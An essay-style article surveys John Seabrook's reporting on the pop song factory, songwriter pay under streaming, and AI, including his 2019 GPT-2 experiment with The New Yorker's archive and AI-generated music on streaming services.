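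PoP died in 1998. His protégé Max Martin, who had sung in a glam-metal band, went on to write for Britney Spears, Katy Perry and Taylor Swift. Martin uses what Seabrook calls "melodic math," in which the syllables of a line must fit the melody exactly, even if the line makes less sense. In the United States, he and Dr. Luke, a guitarist from the *Saturday Night Live* band, wrote Clarkson's "Since U Been Gone."

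In South Korea, Seabrook found companies that manufactured the performers as well. They recruited children, trained them for years in singing, dancing and foreign languages, and put them into groups. Lee Soo-man, the founder of S.M. Entertainment, called his system "cultural technology" and had it written up in a manual that specified even the eye shadow to use in each country.

A system like this gives producers a lot of power over singers. Kesha, whose early hits Dr. Luke produced, sued him in 2014 and accused him of sexual and physical abuse, which he denied. She told the court that her career was "effectively over" until the case was resolved, according to a Los Angeles Times report excerpted by WBUR (2015). They settled in 2023.

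### Does the factory spoil the songs?

In "Hit Charade," his review for *The Atlantic*, Nathaniel Rich focused on how the songwriters are hidden. In a passage quoted by WBUR, he called their role "an open yet closely guarded secret," which record companies and performers protect because the stars' identities are as carefully constructed as the songs. His complaint is about honesty and doesn't depend on the quality of the songs. The Fader's *This Book Explains Our Anxieties About Authorship In Pop* (2015) argued that Seabrook had left large gaps on the question of who counts as a song's author.

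Song factories are a poor explanation for bad songs, because they also made many of the good ones. Bookforum lists the precedents: Tin Pan Alley, where professional songwriters wrote tunes for publishers in the early twentieth century; the Brill Building in New York; and Motown. The tradition of singers writing their own material is only a few decades old, beginning with Bob Dylan and the Beatles. Track-and-hook adds a bias toward sameness, since one track can lead to several songs and a few producers supply most of the stars. It also favors music that catches the ear within seconds over music that takes longer to develop.

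The publisher compares the songs to junk food, with a musical "bliss point" like the one at which snack engineers find people crave a product most. Seabrook knew the field from reporting on PepsiCo's snacks. The comparison fits how the songs are engineered, but it is unfair to the songs themselves because, unlike junk food, they don't make people ill if they have too much.

Seabrook likes the songs more than the comparison suggests. He first heard them as "industrial-strength products," fit for malls and casinos, but was then drawn in. They also gave him and his son something to talk about that they both valued. Christgau thought *The Song Machine* dealt with artistic worth, a worry that runs through *Nobrow*, more clearly and subtly than the earlier book. Seabrook was now asking how the music worked instead of whether he was allowed to like it, and the new question suited him better.

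### Streaming and songwriters' pay

He was gloomier about the writers' income. "The songwriter's comfortable spot amid music's royalty flow has steadily slipped away," he wrote in a February 2016 column excerpted in RightsTech's *Will Streaming Music Kill Songwriting* (2016). A recording involves two copyrights, one in the song and one in the performance, and streaming services pay much more for the second. Songwriters who don't perform can't make up the difference with concert ticket sales. Track-and-hook has produced many such specialists and divides each song's royalties among more of them.

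At the time, American law gave a song's writers and publishers 9.1 cents for each copy sold, or $91,000 for a million copies. The Nation's *Next to Nothing* puts a songwriter's earnings from a million streams at about $35. A buyer can play a song many times, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But even at a hundred plays per copy, a million plays would have brought in $910. Rates also vary a lot between services, and $35 is near the bottom of the range.

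One Grammy-nominated songwriter told Seabrook that "once streaming gets into cars in a big way, it's over," according to RAIN News' *Quick Hits*. Cars mattered because American radio stations pay songwriters, but not performers, when they play a record. Streaming did spread to cars, but songwriting survived. Federal copyright judges later raised the main rate that streaming services owe songwriters and publishers from 10.5 to 15.1 percent of revenue.

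## What has he reported and argued about artificial intelligence?

### Talking computers, scrolls and strawberries

In 1994 Seabrook predicted that intelligent agents would take over part of reporters' work. In "Hello, HAL," a 2008 article named for the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, he examined how well computers could handle language. At BBN Technologies, a research company in Massachusetts, he watched software transcribe customer-service calls and judge callers' moods from their tone of voice.

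The experts Seabrook interviewed didn't expect a computer that could converse, according to Gizmodo's *New Yorker: Why We Won't Have Fully Conversational Robots*. Even recognizing speech was hard, partly because people have so many ways of saying yes. Steven Pinker, a Harvard cognitive scientist, thought natural speech might depend on broad knowledge, which would be "extraordinarily difficult" to give a machine. Engineers had turned instead to statistics and huge amounts of recorded speech. Seabrook cited a 1969 objection from John Pierce of Bell Labs that a machine that recognized speech without understanding it was pointless. The most promising product Seabrook found, which he wrote was "no HAL," was an aggression detector in the pubs of Groningen, in the Netherlands, that alerted the police when voices turned violent.

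Seabrook wrote about the scrolls of Herculaneum, a Roman town that Vesuvius buried in AD 79, in an article that went online on November 9, 2015, as "The Quest to Unlock an Ancient Library" and ran in the November 16 issue as "The Invisible Library." Brent Seales, a computer scientist, wanted to read the scrolls without opening them. He planned to write software that would reverse the crinkling and buckling of a page to flatten it on a screen. University of Kentucky's *The New Yorker Explores Work of Brent Seales* (2015) adds that Seales had just read eight verses of Leviticus this way in another scroll, from Ein Gedi.

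Seabrook later labeled the article "machine learning," a term that fits subsequent work on the scrolls better than the flattening he described. In 2023, entrants in a contest that Seales had helped start trained neural networks to find ink in scans of an unopened Herculaneum scroll.

In April 2019 he published "The Age of Robot Farmers," about machines that might pick strawberries. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Digital Future of Strawberries* explains that farmers had mechanized corn and wheat long before, but soft fruit needs gentle handling, and the picker has to leave the unripe berries behind. Seabrook visited a Florida farm owned by Gary Wishnatzki, who had co-founded a robotics company because he couldn't find enough workers. Its latest picker was thirty feet long and weighed 25,000 pounds, according to Wish Farms, Wishnatzki's company.

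### A sentence to his son

Seabrook's main work on AI is *The Next Word*, published in *The New Yorker*'s October 14, 2019, issue. It opens with Smart Compose, a Gmail feature that predicts the end of a sentence and shows it in gray for the user to accept by pressing Tab. The predictions are based on a year's worth of other people's e-mails, what the user has written so far, and the date. After "Have a," the program is more likely to suggest "good weekend" on a Friday than on a Tuesday.

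For several days Seabrook declined Smart Compose's suggestions. Then, in an e-mail to his son, he typed "I am p," intending to write "pleased." Smart Compose suggested "proud of you," and he pressed Tab to accept. It bothered him that the suggestion was warmer than what he had meant to write, and he wrote that the machine "was more thoughtful than I was."

Later in the article he argues that as programs like this improve, people will accept more of their suggestions, and some will be better than what the writer had in mind. But whatever else a person might have thought of that no program could compute, he writes, "will all be lost." None of his sources makes this point, and it is his most original, because it describes a loss that can occur even when the software works well and nobody lies. The loss is nearly impossible to measure, since unwritten sentences leave no trace. "All" is an overstatement,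 because people can reject a suggestion, and "pleased" was hardly more original than "proud of you."

### How GPT-2 writes

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019. A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The program generates whole paragraphs by picking one of the likelier words, adding it to the text, and repeating the process with the longer text.

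OpenAI trained the model on eight million articles, about forty gigabytes of text, that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and voted up. The model is a neural network, a web of simple calculations whose predictions depend on about 1.5 billion adjustable numbers called parameters. At each step of training, the network predicts the next word in an article, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more probable. The network learns the regular patterns of grammar and the exceptions together, without being given any rules.

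Seabrook explains this clearly, except that he makes GPT-2 sound more dependent on memorized phrases than it was. He asks readers to imagine a person who remembers "each and every combination of words" in those articles. But GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters take up about six gigabytes at four bytes each, so it can't have stored forty gigabytes of text word for word. It has to store patterns that apply to many sentences, which is why it can continue sentences that weren't in its training text.

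Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training on a narrower set of texts. It adjusts the same parameters, so the model keeps its general command of English but writes more like the new texts. Seabrook warned that someone could fine-tune GPT-2 on customer reviews to produce fake ones cheaply, or use it to write political disinformation or false stock reports. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, told him the company was holding back the full version because a piece of writing was no longer "like a certificate" that a person was involved.

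### The experiment with the magazine's archive

Seabrook wanted to know whether GPT-2 could write for *The New Yorker*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, offered to fine-tune the full version on the magazine's archive. OpenAI used all the nonfiction since 2007 and some older articles going back to the 1960s, but no fiction, poetry or cartoons. A person would need almost two weeks of nonstop reading to finish the material, but OpenAI's computers took less than an hour.

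Amodei demonstrated the result on a laptop at the company's office. The screen had a box for the opening text and sliders for the settings. One slider controlled how many of the most likely words the program could choose from at each step. A small pool produces safe, repetitive prose, while a large one produces more surprises and more nonsense.

They first prompted GPT-2 with the opening paragraph of Lillian Ross's 1950 profile of Ernest Hemingway, which describes his farm outside Havana and its cats, dogs, pigeons and three cows. The profile was not in the fine-tuning material. GPT-2 continued in the first person, describing a walk up the path, a plump dog, "a tiny cow of the same name" and a puddle of red gravy in the front yard. In the next passage, Hemingway wore an overcoat "with the body of a ship" and three belts of colorful chain link, and said something in Italian about gouging his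 eye.

At first Seabrook didn't notice the cow or the gravy. The rhythm was so familiar that he assumed the writer knew what cows and gravy were like. After three or four rounds the text drifted from the opening and ended in gibberish. He and Amodei also tried the openings of John Hersey's *Hiroshima* and Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood*. By then his excitement had turned to queasiness at hearing his favorite writers' voices "without their souls."

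Seabrook was impressed that a belt, eyeglasses, cigarettes and Italy all turn up later in Ross's article. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a long profile of a well-traveled man will mention many common objects, and GPT-2 may have learned about Hemingway and Italy from the Reddit-linked articles it was trained on.

Readers of the online version could click at the end of each section to see how the fine-tuned model would continue it. According to a note on methods, the magazine generated more than one continuation each time and chose which to publish. The samples therefore show what GPT-2 could do with an editor's help, and readers can't tell how much worse the rejected ones were.

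On the flight home, Seabrook fed GPT-2 his notes, and it invented quotations from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. They sounded so much like Sutskever that Seabrook worried he would forget which ones were real and print a fake. Plausible inventions are more dangerous to a reporter than gibberish, which is easy to spot. He concluded that GPT-2 couldn't help him write the article but that there were "a million ways it could screw me up."

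A month after the article appeared, anyone could try the full GPT-2 on a public website. Dan Cohen, who wrote a newsletter on technology and the humanities, gave it the opening of *Sense and Sensibility*, and it produced a passage about a Dashwood family with two sons called John. In *GPT-2 and You*, Cohen (2019) mentions the magazine's samples and argues that readers supply much of the meaning in such text because the mind tries to complete whatever it reads. Seabrook's failure to notice the gravy is an example of this tendency.

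### Could prediction become understanding?

Sutskever had said in a lecture that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have "the equivalent of understanding." When Seabrook asked about this claim, Sutskever said he had used "understanding" informally, but he still held that a system that predicts well enough "ought to understand." Being able to follow a proof, for example, helps a great deal in predicting its last line.

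Pinker called GPT-2's output "superficially plausible gobbledygook." He argued that a speaker starts with a meaning and an intention and finds words for them, whereas GPT-2 had only the words. He also expected it to forget how a sentence had begun and so get the grammar wrong. Seabrook's samples contradict that prediction, since GPT-2 was best at grammar.

Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist whose company turned business data into written reports, called the model a very sophisticated card trick. Seabrook replied that writing involves a lot of tricks too. David Ferrucci, who had led the team behind IBM's *Jeopardy!*-playing computer Watson, thought machines could come to understand, though not through machine learning alone. He was betting on a hybrid of machine learning and a system of programmed knowledge.

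Seabrook had GPT-2 continue part of Pinker's reply and asked people to find where Pinker's words ended. Only Ferrucci got it right, and Amodei was among those who failed. GPT-2's part cited a learning scientist named Phil Zuckerman, who doesn't exist.

The test shows that GPT-2 could imitate an expert's tone for a few sentences. It is weak evidence about longer passages, and Seabrook doesn't say how many people took it. The text also contained a clue. Immediately after Pinker's account of language, GPT-2's text turned to what was "essentially wrong with this perspective," so Pinker seemed to reject a view he had just stated. Readers missed the contradiction because they were paying attention to the tone, as Seabrook had with the gravy.

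Seabrook sided mostly with Pinker and Ferrucci. He wrote that GPT-2 couldn't sustain a thought or think about causes. Deep learning, the kind of machine learning that uses large neural networks, had no "pre-coded base of procedural knowledge," so it couldn't use its skill with language to reason. He concluded that an intelligent machine would need both that knowledge and skill with language. He also doubted OpenAI's promise to guard against machines cleverer than people. He observed that the safest course might be to stop trying to build them, but that "isn't part of OpenAI's business plan."

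### How the claims have held up

Seabrook was right about GPT-2 but wrong about deep learning, which has since produced mathematics that no system could produce by imitating the tone of mathematicians. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced three results from its models in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle. Another result showed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain puzzles, is false. The third concerned the mathematical existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks.

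Sutskever's bet looks much the better one, though Ferrucci's supporters could answer that current models do more than predict the next word. Companies also train them by rewarding correct answers, and the models work through long chains of reasoning before they reply. But these additions are more learning, not the store of hand-written procedures that Ferrucci and Seabrook thought a machine would need. A proof can't settle the separate question of whether such a model understands in Pinker's sense. OpenAI called its manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups of people to understand them.

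The closest test for prose is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues. Several AI models and writers with graduate training in creative writing each produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author. Readers compared human and AI passages in pairs without knowing which was which. When the models had only instructions and a few examples, readers with the same graduate training strongly preferred the human passages. The odds ratios for choosing the AI passage were 0.16 on faithfulness to the author's style and 0.13 on quality, where 1 means no preference.

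The researchers then fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works, much as OpenAI had done with the magazine's archive. The preference reversed in favor of the AI, with odds ratios of 8.16 on style and 1.87 on quality. General readers with college degrees favored the AI by an even wider margin.

This is a problem for Seabrook's remark about souls. If trained readers prefer the imitation when they don't know who wrote it, they can't detect the missing soul in the text. He was more careful when he said that a long, structured narrative was beyond GPT-2 "at least for now," and 450 words is too short to show whether later models can write one. He also imagined a "Joycean superauthor" so captivating that people would stop publishing. The study gives some support to the idea that machine prose could captivate readers, since they did like it, but none to the idea that people would stop publishing.

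### Universal, YouTube and AI music

Seabrook's next major article on AI, "The Next Scene," in the February 5, 2024, issue, profiles Lucian Grainge, the head of Universal Music Group, and examines the company's dealings with YouTube and its owner, Google, over AI that generates music. Universal and YouTube had set up a program in which musicians, including Anitta and ABBA's Björn Ulvaeus, would try out such tools. Grainge said publicly that AI would enrich human creativity if the industry could agree on rules and payment.

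HITS Daily Double's *SIR LUCIAN TAKES OVER THE NEW YORKER* puts the article at 8,200 words and notes that it is also a history of Grainge's career. The sign on his father's record and appliance shop in North London capitalized the A and I in "GrAInge," which Seabrook called a spooky coincidence. The trade paper lists eight people quoted in the article. Bono is the only musician, and the others are executives, including the heads of YouTube and Spotify, so most of those listed would own or license the technology.

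That June, Seabrook discussed AI and the music industry on the podcast *Offline*. Crooked Media's *Why The Music Industry Is Embracing AI* (2024) says he explained why record companies, unlike the film and journalism industries, were cautiously welcoming AI, and how their long habit of adopting new technology had already blurred the line between human and machine work. Track-and-hook is a clear example, since software supplies much of the backing before a singer is involved. The program also raised the question of whether large amounts of "lowbrow AI slop" would reduce artists' earnings.

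"Embracing" overstated what the companies were doing. Six days before the episode came out, the three largest, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio, two startups that generate songs on request, for copying recordings to train their models. The companies wanted AI on their own terms, and two of them have largely got it. WBUR (2026) reported that by early 2026 Warner had settled with Suno, Warner and Universal had licensed music to Udio, and Sony was still in court. After its deal with Universal, Udio stopped users from downloading the songs they had made, and many left.

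The streaming service Deezer was receiving almost 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in 2026, up from 10,000 in January 2025, according to company figures reported by StereoNET. On peak days in June, they made up more than half of new uploads. Seabrook had feared something similar for writing in 2019, when he imagined machine text pouring out "like a burst water main" until it drowned human voices.

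But the AI tracks account for only one to three percent of Deezer's streams. In 2025, up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent, which generally means someone had programmed computers to play the tracks so they could collect royalties. At that rate, human plays of AI music would make up less than half a percent of all streams.

Deezer's policy explains some of the difference. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the company has kept more than 42 million AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations, so listeners rarely come across one by accident. The figures show that a service can limit the spread of AI-generated music if it can detect it, but they are weaker evidence of what people would choose on a service that didn't try. AI-generated music can reduce artists' pay even if nobody likes it. Streaming services usually divide a pool of money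 according to how often each track plays, so any fake plays that a service misses take money from musicians with real listeners.
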